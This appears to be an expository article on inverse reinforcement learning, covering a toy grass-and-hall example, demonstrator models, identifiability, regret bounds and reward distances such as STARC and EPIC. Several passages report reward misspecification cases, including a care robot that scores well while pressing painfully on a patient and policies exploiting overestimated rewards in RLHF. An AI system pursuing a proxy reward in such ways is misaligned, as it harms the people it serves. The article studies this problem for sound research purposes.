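# Which data is enough to learn a person's reward function, and how to ask a demonstrator for it

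## The problem of learning a reward from a demonstrator

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the task of working out what a demonstrator wants from what they do. The demonstrator can be a person or a simulated expert. A reward function represents what they want by assigning a number to each state of the world, or to each action in a state. IRL reverses reinforcement learning, which takes a reward function as given and searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward.

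Learning a reward from a demonstrator is a machine learning problem with earlier origins in control engineering and closely related work in economics. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the largest published use of this kind of learning. Google Maps researchers inferred from 110 million trips how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

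### States, actions and values in a small world

A robot stands on a patch of grass beside a hall. At each step on the grass, it can stay or go to the hall. Once in the hall, it can only stay. "Grass" and "hall" are the states, and "stay" and "go" are the actions. The transition probabilities, or dynamics, give the chance of each next state, given the current state and action. Here, staying always keeps the robot where it is, and going always takes it to the hall. The states, actions and transition probabilities together make up the environment.

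Suppose that staying earns a reward of 1 at every step, going earns 10.62 once, and the hall earns 0. Comparing these requires a discount factor γ, the number a reward is multiplied by for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 1 now, 0.9 one step later and 0.81 the step after. A robot that stayed forever would collect 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, while a robot that went at once would collect 10.62.

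A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. The value of a state under a policy is the discounted reward that the robot can expect from there on, and the optimal value V\* is the most that any policy can achieve. In this world V\* is 10.62 on the grass and 0 in the hall. The Q-value of an action is the reward for taking it now plus the discounted value of wherever it leads:

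Q\*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V\*(s′)

where s is the present state, a the action, r the reward, p the transition probability, and the sum runs over the possible next states s′. Going has a Q-value of 10.62 + 0.9 × 0 = 10.62. Staying for one step and then acting as well as possible has a Q-value of 1 + 0.9 × 10.62 = 10.56. The best policy is therefore to go, though only by a small margin.

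The value of a state is in turn the largest Q-value of any action available there, a relation called Bellman's equation. As Rawat and Rust explain, the equation has exactly one solution. Anyone who knows the environment, the discount factor and the reward can work out every value, and from those values the best behaviour.

### The inverse problem

Now a learner watches a person steer the robot. The learner knows the environment, the discount factor and that the hall is worth 0, but it doesn't know the numbers 1 and 10.62. It has to infer the rewards for staying and going from what the person does.

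Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, split this task into two steps. The learner first estimates the person's policy by counting their choices. If the person is on the grass and chooses to stay 800 times out of 1,000, their policy there is to stay with a probability of about 0.8, and enough data makes this estimate as precise as needed. The learner then infers the reward from the policy. This step is harder because many different rewards usually fit the same policy, even when the policy is known perfectly.

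A learner that knows the person's rewards, and not just their policy, can work out what to do when the environment changes. Suppose the door to the hall begins to stick, so that an attempt to go succeeds only half the time. The learner can't tell what to do now from how often the person stayed when the door worked. If it knew the rewards, it could put them back into Bellman's equation with the new transition probabilities. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) draws the same contrast between a copied policy, which is tied to the dynamics in which the learner copied it, and a reward, which can in principle carry over to other dynamics.

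### Why show behaviour when one could write down a reward?

The reward for chess is easy to write: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw. For most tasks, it is harder. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of driving, where people may find it difficult to say exactly how to trade off the different things they want, but can readily demonstrate what they mean.

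*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists some of what a driving reward has to weigh: progress, time, collisions, the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' comfort, and effects on everyone outside the car. The paper also examines reward functions from the research literature, nine of which allowed a simple comparison between a car that stays parked and a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine gave the car that crashed the higher total reward. The paper then calculates how often a car could crash before each reward function would favour leaving it parked. Even the strictest of the nine would favour driving at 2,000 times the estimated crash rate for drunk drivers aged 16 and 17 in the United States. Expert teams designed these reward functions, and all eight teams that described their process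 had tuned the reward by trial and error.

Trial and error is slow as well as unreliable. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 practitioners to set the eight weights of a reward function for landing a simulated spacecraft. Those who worked without help adjusted the weights about 50 times on average, and agents trained on their final rewards landed on the pad in 20% of attempts. The others saw a running score of how well their reward agreed with an expert's choices between pairs of recorded landings. They still needed 44 adjustments, but their agents succeeded 63% of the time. With five people in one group and six in the other, the size of the gap is very uncertain. The result is still relevant here because the help consisted of an expert's judgements about behaviour.

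Language models can now do much of the reward writing. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares such methods, reports that the rewards they produce typically far surpass human-written ones. The process is still a loop of proposing a reward, training on it, looking at the result and revising. A high score also doesn't guarantee good behaviour. In one simulated care task, a robot trained to scratch a patient's itch did well on the benchmark's own reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, enough to cause severe pain. Whether a person or a model writes the reward, someone has to supply information about what people want, and behaviour is one source of it.

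### From control engineering to machine learning

Engineers studied the inverse problem long before machine learning researchers did. Bellman and Kalaba (1963), in *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, asked which criteria would lead to a given optimal policy, and solved some simple cases. The better-known starting point is Kalman (1964), who looked for every performance index (the engineers' counterpart of a reward function) that makes a given control law optimal. Kalman gave a complete analysis for linear systems with a single control variable and quadratic costs. In that setting, a stable control law is optimal for some quadratic cost exactly when its feedback passes a test at every frequency. Engineers already associated this test with feedback that reduces the effect of variations in a system's components.

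In the NASA report *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, Obermayer and Muckler (1965) applied Kalman's question to human operators. They asked by what criteria a person at the controls is performing optimally, if the person is doing so at all. They asked because engineers found it very hard to define "optimal", and many tried one performance index after another until the result looked good. Their data were inconclusive, but they also saw that any control system, even an unstable one, is optimal for some index if the choice of index is unrestricted.

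Economists took up related questions in the 1970s and later built models that infer people's preferences from sequences of choices. In machine learning, Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998 under the name inverse reinforcement learning. A summary on the forum LessWrong gives two of his motives. The rewards that drive humans and animals are not directly visible, and a learner that has to pick up a task from a demonstration may do better if it first works out the demonstrator's reward. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave the first algorithms. They characterised all the rewards for which an observed policy is optimal. Because there are many, they proposed choosing one that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from the alternatives. This heuristic picked one reward but gave no way to tell whether it was the right one.

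### Three models of the demonstrator

To infer a reward from behaviour, the learner needs an assumption about how the reward produces the behaviour. Ng and Russell assumed an optimal demonstrator, who always takes a best action. In the grass-and-hall world, this person goes to the hall every time. The learner can conclude that going is at least as good as staying, but it can't tell how much better, and a thousand more demonstrations would add no information.

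Most recent work assumes a noisily rational demonstrator, who takes better actions more often. In the Boltzmann model, the probability of an action grows exponentially with its optimal Q-value:

π(a | s) = exp(β Q\*(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q\*(s, a′))

where the sum runs over all the actions a′ available in the state. The general name for this formula is a softmax. The inverse temperature β sets how reliable the person is. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows without limit the person becomes optimal. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use this model and, as is usual, treat β as known.

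The other common model adds a term to what the demonstrator is maximising. At each step the person receives the reward plus 1/β times the entropy of the policy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the actions. The best policy for this combined goal is again a softmax, but over different Q-values. In place of V\*, the value of the next state becomes

V(s) = (1/β) log Σ exp(β Q(s, a))

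which is a smoothed version of the maximum and always at least as large. The difference between the two models fits in a sentence: a Boltzmann demonstrator may slip now but rates each action as if every later action will be the best one, while an entropy-regularised demonstrator expects later actions to vary too and counts that variety as a benefit.

This sounds like a technicality. With β = 1 and the rewards from before, it changes the behaviour completely:

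| Demonstrator | Q-value of staying | Q-value of going | Probability of staying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 10.56 | 10.62 | 0% |
| Boltzmann | 10.56 | 10.62 | 48% |
| Entropy-regularised | 12.01 | 10.62 | 80% |

The entropy-regularised demonstrator mostly stays on the grass, even though going to the hall earns more reward. This is because it gets an entropy bonus when it has a choice of actions, which it has at every step on the grass but never in the hall.

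The model has a more natural reading that doesn't give the person a bonus for randomness. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that it matches a standard model from economics, in which people always choose what is best for them at that moment, but each option carries a small random attraction that the observer cannot see. On this reading, staying on the grass keeps both options open in case one of them looks better next time. The two accounts predict exactly the same data, so observing more of the person's choices cannot tell them apart.

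In both noisy models, the demonstrator's mistakes help the learner because they show how much better one action is than another. If a person stays four times as often as they go, the Q-value of staying must be higher than that of going by (log 4)/β, or about 1.39/β. An optimal demonstrator never reveals the size of this difference. The inference depends on the model being right, and real people may fit none of the three.

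### Waiting for data and asking for it

In passive learning, the learner cannot choose which situations its data covers. Kang describes the typical case as a fixed log of states, actions and next states, with no rewards.

For example, a year of recordings from a careful commuter would contain thousands of examples of keeping to a lane and stopping at lights, but quite possibly none of a child running out between parked cars. A reward function that treats hitting the child as a catastrophe and one that treats it as a minor harm could fit those recordings almost equally well. More recordings of the same commute would help very little. Bajgar and colleagues note more generally that the risky situations in which people most need an AI system to be reliable may be rare in naturally occurring data.

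Even the robot's small world has this problem. An entropy-regularised demonstrator who stays on the grass 80% of the time makes an average of five choices there before the robot ends up in the hall. There is nothing to choose in the hall, so a longer recording gives the learner no more information. To learn more, the learner needs someone to put the robot back on the grass.

In interactive learning, the learner can ask the demonstrator for specific data. Such a request is called a query, and researchers have studied several forms of it. Bajgar and colleagues let the learner choose the starting state, so that a person in a driving simulator could begin just before a hazard. Villin and colleagues let the learner choose the environment, for instance by changing the road conditions in the simulator. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) study an agent that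 acts for a person in a sequence of tasks. The person gives a demonstration each time the agent surprises them by acting worse than they would have. In some versions of the problem, the agent can choose the tasks. A learner can also ask which of two recorded drives the person prefers. Bajgar and colleagues note that such an answer generally gives less information than a demonstration, but is a useful alternative when people find it hard to demonstrate the task well.

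All of this takes up the person's time. Changing the friction in a simulator takes almost no effort, as Villin and colleagues point out, while every demonstration of a robotics task requires a skilled operator. The first question, setting aside the person's time, is which data would be enough to determine the reward, or at least to determine it well enough to act on. The commuter's recordings could be insufficient however long they ran. The second question is how to get enough data with the least demand on the person. A learner that asked for a demonstration of every hazard in every kind of weather might get all the data it needed but waste most of the driver's time.

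## What makes a learned reward good enough

A learner could try to recover the exact rewards behind a person's behaviour, such as 1 for staying on the grass and 10.62 for going to the hall. It could also look for a reward that produces the same behaviour, either in every environment or only in the one where the learner will act. Or it could accept a reward that leads to different behaviour, as long as that behaviour is almost as good for the person. Whether the data is enough depends on which of these the learner is aiming for, because each needs different data.

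### The same behaviour everywhere

A learner can act optimally without knowing the exact rewards. Adding a constant c to every reward adds c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ) to every policy's value, and multiplying every reward by a positive number multiplies every policy's value by that number. Neither change affects how the policies rank, so the best policy in any environment stays the best.

The constant has to apply everywhere. Adding 1 to every step on the grass and in the hall raises the value of staying forever from 10 to 20, and the value of going from 10.62 to 20.62. Adding 1 on the grass alone would raise the value of going only to 11.62, and staying would become the better choice. Rescaling keeps the best policy the same but changes how a noisily rational demonstrator behaves, because doubling every reward has the same effect on their choices as doubling β.

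Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call two reward functions behaviourally equivalent if they have the same optimal policies in every environment with the same states, whatever the actions, dynamics and discount factor. They study rewards that depend only on the state. For these, they prove that two rewards are equivalent exactly when one is a shifted and positively rescaled copy of the other. (If rewards can also depend on the action and the next state, potential shaping is harmless too. It adds the discounted next-state value of some function and subtracts its current value.)

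This result lets them put every reward function into a standard form. They subtract the lowest reward from every reward and divide by the range, so the worst state gets 0 and the best gets 1. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 become 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. An algorithm ε-identifies the reward if, in every state, the standard form of its answer is within ε of the standard form of the true reward.

The definition makes an exception for a person whose true reward is the same in every state. Such a person has no reason to prefer any behaviour, and might act exactly like someone with strong preferences. An algorithm that always recognised the indifferent person would then have to misjudge the person with strong preferences.

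### The same best policy in one environment

ε-identification asks for accuracy in every state, including states that may never matter. A learner that will act in a single known environment could aim just to find the best policy there. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, show what this target leaves out. Suppose an agent can reach three states, and the user likes A best, then B, then C. The agent has learned that A is best, then C, then B. It goes to A, as it should, and anyone who watched it would conclude that it had learned the right reward. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the state the user likes least.

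Even in a fixed environment, how a reward ranks the policies below the best one can matter, because training often stops short of the best policy. An agent that doesn't learn to reach A might go to C instead. So some researchers aim for a reward that ranks all policies in the environment correctly, which is stricter than getting only the best one right.

### Testing whether a kind of data suits a purpose

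Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a general test of whether a source of data can reach a given target. Let f(R) be everything that unlimited data of some kind would show if R were the true reward. Let g(R) be whatever the learner wants to work out, such as the best policy in a particular environment. The data is enough for the purpose if, for any two rewards R₁ and R₂,

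f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

Any two rewards that the learner cannot distinguish using the data must lead to the same answer. The learner then doesn't need to know which reward is true.

Take the entropy-regularised demonstrator with β = 1, who stays on the grass 80% of the time. The learner wants the best policy in this same world, without the entropy bonus. Copying the person's most frequent action would be a mistake, since going earns more than staying. But the learner can use the model of the demonstrator, in which these frequencies put the Q-value of staying log 4 above that of going. The smoothed value of being on the grass is then the Q-value of going plus log 5. Since the hall is worth 0, the Q-value of going is just its reward, and so

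r(stay) + 0.9 (r(go) + log 5) − r(go) = log 4,

which simplifies to r(go) ≈ 10 r(stay) + 0.62. Infinitely many pairs of rewards satisfy this equation. In all of them, going at once is worth about 0.62 more than staying forever, which is worth 10 r(stay). The best policy is always to go, so the data passes the test.

Now suppose the door sticks half the time, and each attempt earns the reward for going. An agent that keeps trying collects r(go)/(1 − 0.45) on average. The learner still has only the recordings from when the door worked.

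| r(stay) | r(go) | Best policy, working door | Value of staying, sticking door | Value of trying to go, sticking door | Best policy, sticking door |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.62 | go | 10 | 19.3 | go |
| 0 | 0.62 | go | 0 | 1.1 | go |
| −5 | −49.38 | go | −50 | −89.8 | stay |

All three rewards would have produced the same recordings, but they imply different actions when the door sticks. The data was enough for the old environment but isn't enough for the new one, and more recordings of the same kind wouldn't help.

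The failure can be much worse if rewards may depend on the next state. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward can then fit the data perfectly in the first environment and still take any expected value for each action whose transition probabilities have changed, so the learner has no guarantee about those actions. A learner that can rule out rewards that depend on the next state is in a better position.

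Data can also be insufficient in the environment it came from. Suppose a person compares three outcomes and never makes a mistake. The learner then has to choose between the middle outcome for certain and a coin toss between the best and the worst. If the outcomes are worth 1, 0.6 and 0, it should take the middle one, but if they are worth 1, 0.4 and 0, it should toss the coin. The person's comparisons are identical in both cases. They would differ if the person made Boltzmann-distributed mistakes.

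The test assumes unlimited data and a correct model of the demonstrator, and it gives only a yes or a no. With finite data, we need to estimate how much worse a policy would perform under the true reward if it were optimized for a wrong one.

### Regret, and regret in the worst environment

Regret measures that cost. It is the value lost, by the true reward R, when an agent acts on the learned reward R̂:

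Regret(R̂, P) = J(π\*, R, P) − J(π̂, R, P)

Here J is the value of a policy in environment P, π\* is the best policy for the true reward, and π̂ is the best policy for the learned one. A learner that stayed on the grass forever would have the wrong policy, but its regret would be only 0.62 out of a possible 10.62.

If the agent may have to act in several environments, the natural target is its largest regret in any of them, because an average could hide a disaster in one environment. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call a reward ε-transferable to a set of environments if its regret is at most ε in every one of them. Villin and colleagues try to minimise the same worst-case quantity over the environments in which their learner can ask for demonstrations. Both papers count the entropy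 bonus as part of the value. This makes the best policy unique, so there is no need to decide which of several equally good policies the agent would pick.

The third reward in the table shows how much worst-case regret depends on the choice of environments. A learner that learned −5 and −49.38 would have no regret while the door worked. With the sticking door, it would stay put and earn 10 under the true reward, when it could have earned 19.3. Its worst-case regret over the two environments is therefore 9.3.

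ε-identification limits regret in every environment at once. If two rewards differ by at most ε in every state, the value of any policy differs by at most ε/(1 − γ), and an agent that optimises the wrong reward loses at most twice that. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the loss is at most 0.2, on a scale where the best conceivable value is 10. This is a strong guarantee, but it requires the learner to know the reward of every state almost exactly. A learner with a short list of environments to worry about can often get by with less.

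### Measuring the distance between two rewards

One way to measure regret is to train an agent on the learned reward and score it by the true one. This takes a lot of computation, and as Gleave and colleagues point out, a bad score could mean that the reward was wrong or that the training failed. The score also applies only to the environment used for the test. Researchers have therefore looked for a way to compare two reward functions directly.

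Subtracting the learned reward from the true one doesn't work as a measure of how good the learned reward is. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, note that multiplying a reward by a million changes its values greatly but leaves its ranking of policies the same. A tiny reward and its negative have almost the same values but rank all policies in opposite orders.

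Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, solve this problem with a family of distances that take three steps to compute:

1. Canonicalise. Replace each reward with a standard representative of all the rewards that differ from it only by potential shaping or by moving reward between possible next states without changing the expected amount. One way is to pick any fixed policy and record how much better or worse each action is than following that policy.
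2. Normalise. Divide the result by its overall size, so that scale no longer matters.
3. Compare. Measure the ordinary distance between the two results.

In the grass-and-hall world, let the fixed policy be to stay forever. Staying then scores 0, and going scores r(go) − 10 r(stay). With the working door, going scores 0.62 under all three rewards in the table, so the distance between any two of them is 0. With the sticking door, going scores r(go) − 5.5 r(stay), which is 5.12 for the first reward and −21.88 for the third. After normalising, these become 1 and −1, which are as far apart as two rewards can be. The distance has to be computed separately for each environment, and here the first and third rewards differ only in the environment where the third goes wrong.

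A STARC distance between the learned and true rewards gives both an upper and a lower bound on regret. Regret is defined broadly here, as the true reward an agent loses when it switches from one policy to another that the learned reward ranks at least as high. The loss is measured as a share of the gap in true reward between the best and worst policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that this loss is never more than a constant times the distance, and that some switch loses at least a smaller constant times the distance. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for low regret of this kind.

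The upper bound holds because two standardised rewards that are close give every policy nearly the same value. Switching to a policy with at least as high a value under the learned reward can therefore lose at most twice the largest difference between the two values. For the lower bound, each policy can be treated as a point whose coordinates are how often it makes each transition, and each reward as a direction in the same space. A policy's value depends on how far it lies along the reward's direction. If the directions of the learned and true rewards differ, some two policies have equal value under the learned reward but different values under the true one, and the loss from switching to the worse policy grows with the angle between the directions.

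Measuring regret as a share of what is at stake can give a small error the worst possible score. If staying forever is worth 10 and going is worth 10.01, a learner that values going at 9.99 will stay and lose 0.01. That is all its choice could affect, so its reward is at the maximum distance from the truth. Someone who cares about the absolute loss would call the same reward excellent.

### Why an earlier distance lacks these bounds

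Gleave and colleagues had earlier proposed EPIC, a distance that removes potential shaping by averaging over chosen distributions of states and actions, and then computes √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the two resulting rewards. EPIC doesn't use the transition dynamics, so it can compare rewards even when the agent's eventual environment is unknown.

The regret of the best policy for the learned reward is at most 16K‖R‖/(1 − γ) times the EPIC distance, where ‖R‖ is the size of the true reward. K is the largest factor by which any transition is more frequent under an optimal policy than in the data used to compute the distance. This bound can be very loose. If the data covers all transitions evenly in a world with 32 states and 4 actions, K can be as high as 4,096, and with γ = 0.95 the factor 16K/(1 − γ) then exceeds a million.

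Skalse and colleagues show that no such bound exists for regret as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies' returns. Two rewards can be opposites on every transition that can happen but share the same enormous reward for one that cannot. Their correlation is then close to 1, so their EPIC distance is close to 0, but an agent trained on one would do as badly as possible by the other. The earlier bound still holds because the enormous reward also makes ‖R‖ enormous. EPIC distance gives no lower bound on regret either, since some pairs of rewards rank all policies alike in every environment and still have a positive EPIC distance.

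Gleave and colleagues had already acknowledged the missing lower bound, and argued that no distance could have one for arbitrary environments. If the next state is random whatever the agent does, every policy is equally good and regret is always zero. STARC avoids this objection by using the environment's dynamics, so a low STARC distance in one environment guarantees nothing about another.

The difference between EPIC and STARC is smaller in practice than in theory. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, Skalse and colleagues found a correlation with regret of 0.78 for EPIC and 0.86 for the corresponding version of STARC. In a simulated robot arm, where they had to estimate the distance from samples, the estimates put four alternative rewards in the expected order of similarity to the original. But they estimated the distance between the original and a shaped copy of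 it at 0.90, when the true distance was 0. Estimates like these can rank candidate rewards, but they can't show that a candidate is within a given distance of the true reward.

The STARC paper describes its distances as needing little computation, but Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) object in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* that these distances require value functions, which can take about as much computation as training a policy. Comparing rewards directly was meant to avoid that training. The three researchers also criticise EPIC because it needs samples of most transitions. In a 10 × 10 grid there are at least 10,000 conceivable transitions, but an agent that can only move to neighbouring squares will make fewer than 400 of them, and the missing ones distort EPIC's result.

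Computing any of these distances requires the true reward, which a learner doesn't have in deployment. The distances are useful for benchmarks, where the researcher wrote the true reward, and for proofs about what an algorithm will achieve.

### A good fit with a bad result

A learner can measure how well a reward fits its data. *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) measures fit by how far the demonstrator falls short of the best policy according to the candidate reward. If the shortfall is zero, the demonstrations are optimal for that reward. Regret is how far the learner falls short of the best policy according to the true reward, which the learner doesn't know. A reward of zero everywhere fits any demonstration perfectly but gives the learner no guidance.

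Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour construct a less obvious case, in which a learned reward fits the demonstrations in two environments almost perfectly but gets the person's wishes backwards. There are two states, and the demonstrators get a reward of 1 for each step in the good one. In the first environment, the next state is bad with a probability of 75% whatever the demonstrator does. In the second, the probability is 25%, except that one action in the bad state raises it very slightly. The learner concludes that the bad state is the good one. This reversed reward fits the first demonstrator perfectly and the second almost perfectly, because neither could do much to affect the next state. In a third environment, an agent in the good state can choose whether to leave, and the reversed reward favors leaving.

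The same gap appears when a learner predicts rewards directly and checks its average error. Suppose a delivery robot can take a road, where the true reward is 1 per step, or an alley, where it is 0. The learned reward is correct for the road but is 1.1 for the alley. Only one in 1,000 recorded steps was in the alley, so the average error is 0.0011. A robot that maximizes the learned reward will spend every step in the alley. With γ = 0.9, its true discounted return is 0, instead of the 10 it would get by staying on the road.

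A low average error can still guarantee low regret if the data covers the situations that the truly best policy and the learned policy visit. Let e be the average error, and let K again be the largest factor by which either policy visits any situation more often than the data does. The regret is at most 2Ke/(1 − γ). For the robot, K is 1,000, so guaranteeing a regret below 1 requires an average error below 0.00005. If half the recorded steps had been in the alley, K would be 2, and an average error below 0.025 would be enough.

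Developers of language models face this problem when they train a model on a reward learned from people's comparisons of its responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that accuracy on held-out comparisons isn't enough, because optimisation favours responses whose reward the learner has overestimated. As a precaution, developers commonly penalise the model for moving away from a reference policy. The best policy under this penalty multiplies the reference probability of each response by an exponential function of its predicted reward. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) weights prediction errors in the same way to judge how much they matter. The penalty also limits K. If predicted rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the penalty has a weight of 0.5, no response can become more than e², or about 7.4, times as likely as it was under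 the reference policy.

Another approach keeps correcting the reward while the policy changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) periodically retrains the reward on the original comparisons, giving more weight to responses that the current policy is more likely to produce. This significantly improved results on summarisation and chatbot tasks. But reweighting can only use existing data, so if the robot's records contained no steps in the alley, it could not correct the reward there, and the learner would have to ask someone for new data.

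## What demonstrations in one environment leave undetermined

Suppose a learner watches one person act in one environment for long enough to learn the person's policy exactly. It also knows the transition probabilities and the discount factor, and has the right model of the demonstrator. Many reward functions still fit the policy, and how many depends on whether the person always takes a best action or sometimes takes a worse one.

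### What perfect choices imply

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell gave the condition under which a reward function makes the demonstrator's behaviour optimal. In the simplest version, the reward R depends only on the state. Every action in a state then earns the same immediate reward, so the best action is the one whose next state has the highest value on average. Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the condition from this observation.

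Let P_a be the table of transition probabilities under action a, with one row for each state, and let P_π be the table in which each row follows the observed policy. The values under that policy satisfy V = R + γP_πV, so V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every action a and in every state,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

The left side is the expected value of the next state after the observed action, minus the same quantity after action a.

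In the grass-and-hall world, suppose each step on the grass earns g, each step in the hall earns h, and the person always goes to the hall. With γ = 0.9, being in the hall is worth 10h and being on the grass is worth g + 9h. The person's choice is optimal if 10h ≥ g + 9h, which simplifies to h ≥ g. If both rewards must lie between −1 and 1, the pairs (g, h) that fit this behavior fill half of a square. When rewards can also depend on the action, each action the person passes up still gives one linear inequality. If the hall is worth 0, passing up the chance to stay on the grass gives r(go) ≥ 10 r(stay), where r(go) and r(stay) are the rewards for leaving the grass and staying on it.

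The consistent set is the set of rewards that could have produced the data. Each inequality restricts the rewards to one side of a flat boundary. With upper and lower limits on the rewards, the consistent set is therefore a convex polytope, a region with flat faces and no dents, so an average of two rewards in the set is also in the set. The all-zero reward is always in the set because it turns every inequality into 0 ≥ 0.

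Skalse and colleagues exclude the all-zero reward by assuming that the demonstrator takes every best action at least some of the time, so a person with no preferences would sometimes stay. This hardly narrows the set of possible rewards, since the true reward divided by a billion still fits. Cao and colleagues mention another uninformative solution, which rewards the observed action in each state and gives 0 for all others. If the amount is the same in every state, a reward of this kind fits whatever policy was observed.

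*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) restates the result in terms of how much discounted time a policy spends on each action in each state. The policy's value is the sum of these amounts, each multiplied by the corresponding reward. A reward function fits if no achievable allocation of time earns more than the demonstrator's. The paper fixes the scale by requiring rewards to be non-negative and sum to 1. This excludes the all-zero reward, but a reward that is equal everywhere still fits.

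### The square that nobody can detect

Amin and Singh use a maze to show that different reward functions can explain the same behavior. From every square, the person takes a shortest route to square x and stays there. The simplest explanation is that only x is rewarding. Another is that a second square, y, has a smaller reward, so the person passes through y when it lies on a shortest route to x but never makes a detour for it. Both explanations produce the same policy, so we cannot distinguish them using any recording from this maze.

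A straight corridor shows how widely the rewards that fit the same behavior can vary. Square x is at one end and square y is five steps away, with at least one more square beyond y. Each step that ends on x earns 1, each step that ends on y earns an unknown amount, and all other steps earn 0. With γ = 0.9, walking to x and staying there is optimal from every square if the reward for y is between −5.9 and 0.66. Above 0.66, a person standing on y would do better to stay, and below −5.9, a person on the far side of y would do better not to cross it. A learner who sees the person walk to x and stay there therefore can't tell whether the person likes y or hates it.

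Ng and Russell's heuristic would still choose a reward for y, without any evidence about it. The heuristic maximizes the total margin by which the observed actions beat the next-best ones, minus a penalty for large rewards. If the other rewards in the corridor are held fixed and there is no penalty, it gives y the lowest reward allowed, because lowering y's reward increases the margin in favor of walking on from y. With a large enough penalty, it gives y a reward of 0.

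Amin and Singh distinguish two sources of ambiguity:

- Representational ambiguity covers the all-zero reward, and the shifted and rescaled copies of the true reward. An optimal demonstrator's behaviour cannot rule these out in any environment.
- Experimental ambiguity covers rewards that would lead to different behaviour somewhere, but not in the environment the learner has seen. The reward of y is an example, and moving the walls of the maze can expose it.

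### Potential shaping

Some ways of changing a reward leave behaviour alone for a reason that is easy to see. Potential shaping, which Ng and colleagues analysed in 1999, takes any function Φ of the state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a long run of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted additions are

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) + γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂) + …

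Everything cancels except −Φ(s₀). The person has no control over where they start, so every policy gains or loses the same amount.

In the grass-and-hall world, if Φ is c on the grass and 0 in the hall, the hall's reward stays at 0. Shaping adds −0.1c to the reward for staying and −c to the reward for going. If those rewards start at 1 and 10.62, they become 0 and 0.62 when c = 10, and −5 and −49.38 when c = 60. The original pair and these two are the three reward functions that fitted the same recordings earlier but led to different actions when the door stuck.

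That disagreement arises because those rewards had one number for each action, whatever happened next. The cancellation works for any dynamics when shaping depends on the state the person reaches, but the −60 that shaping adds to going assumes that going leads to the hall. If the door sticks and the person remains on the grass, proper shaping would add only −6. A learner that stores a single number per action has built the old transition probabilities into its reward, and the number is wrong once they change.

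### One free number for each state

Potential shaping turns out to be the only ambiguity left when the demonstrator is entropy-regularised and rewards depend on the state and action. For this demonstrator, log π(a | s) = β(Q(s, a) − V(s)), where V is the smoothed value. Replacing Q with the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, and writing v for the unknown value function, gives

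r(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

The learner knows every term on the right-hand side except v. Cao and colleagues prove that v can assign any number to each state, and that for each choice of v, exactly one reward function produces the observed policy and has v as its value function.

The proof is by substitution. With this reward, the Q-value of each action is v(s) + (1/β) log π(a | s). The smoothed maximum of these Q-values is v(s) + (1/β) log Σ π(a | s), which equals v(s) because the probabilities sum to 1. So v satisfies the smoothed Bellman equation. Since that equation has only one solution, v is the demonstrator's value function, and a softmax over the Q-values gives π.

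For the demonstrator who stays on the grass 80% of the time, with γ = 0.9, β = 1 and v(hall) = 0, the formula becomes

r(stay) = log 0.8 + 0.1 v(grass)

r(go) = log 0.2 + v(grass)

| v(grass) | r(stay) | r(go) | Q-value of staying | Q-value of going | Probability of staying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −1.61 | −0.22 | −1.61 | 80% |
| 1 | −0.12 | −0.61 | 0.78 | −0.61 | 80% |
| 12.23 | 1.00 | 10.62 | 12.01 | 10.62 | 80% |

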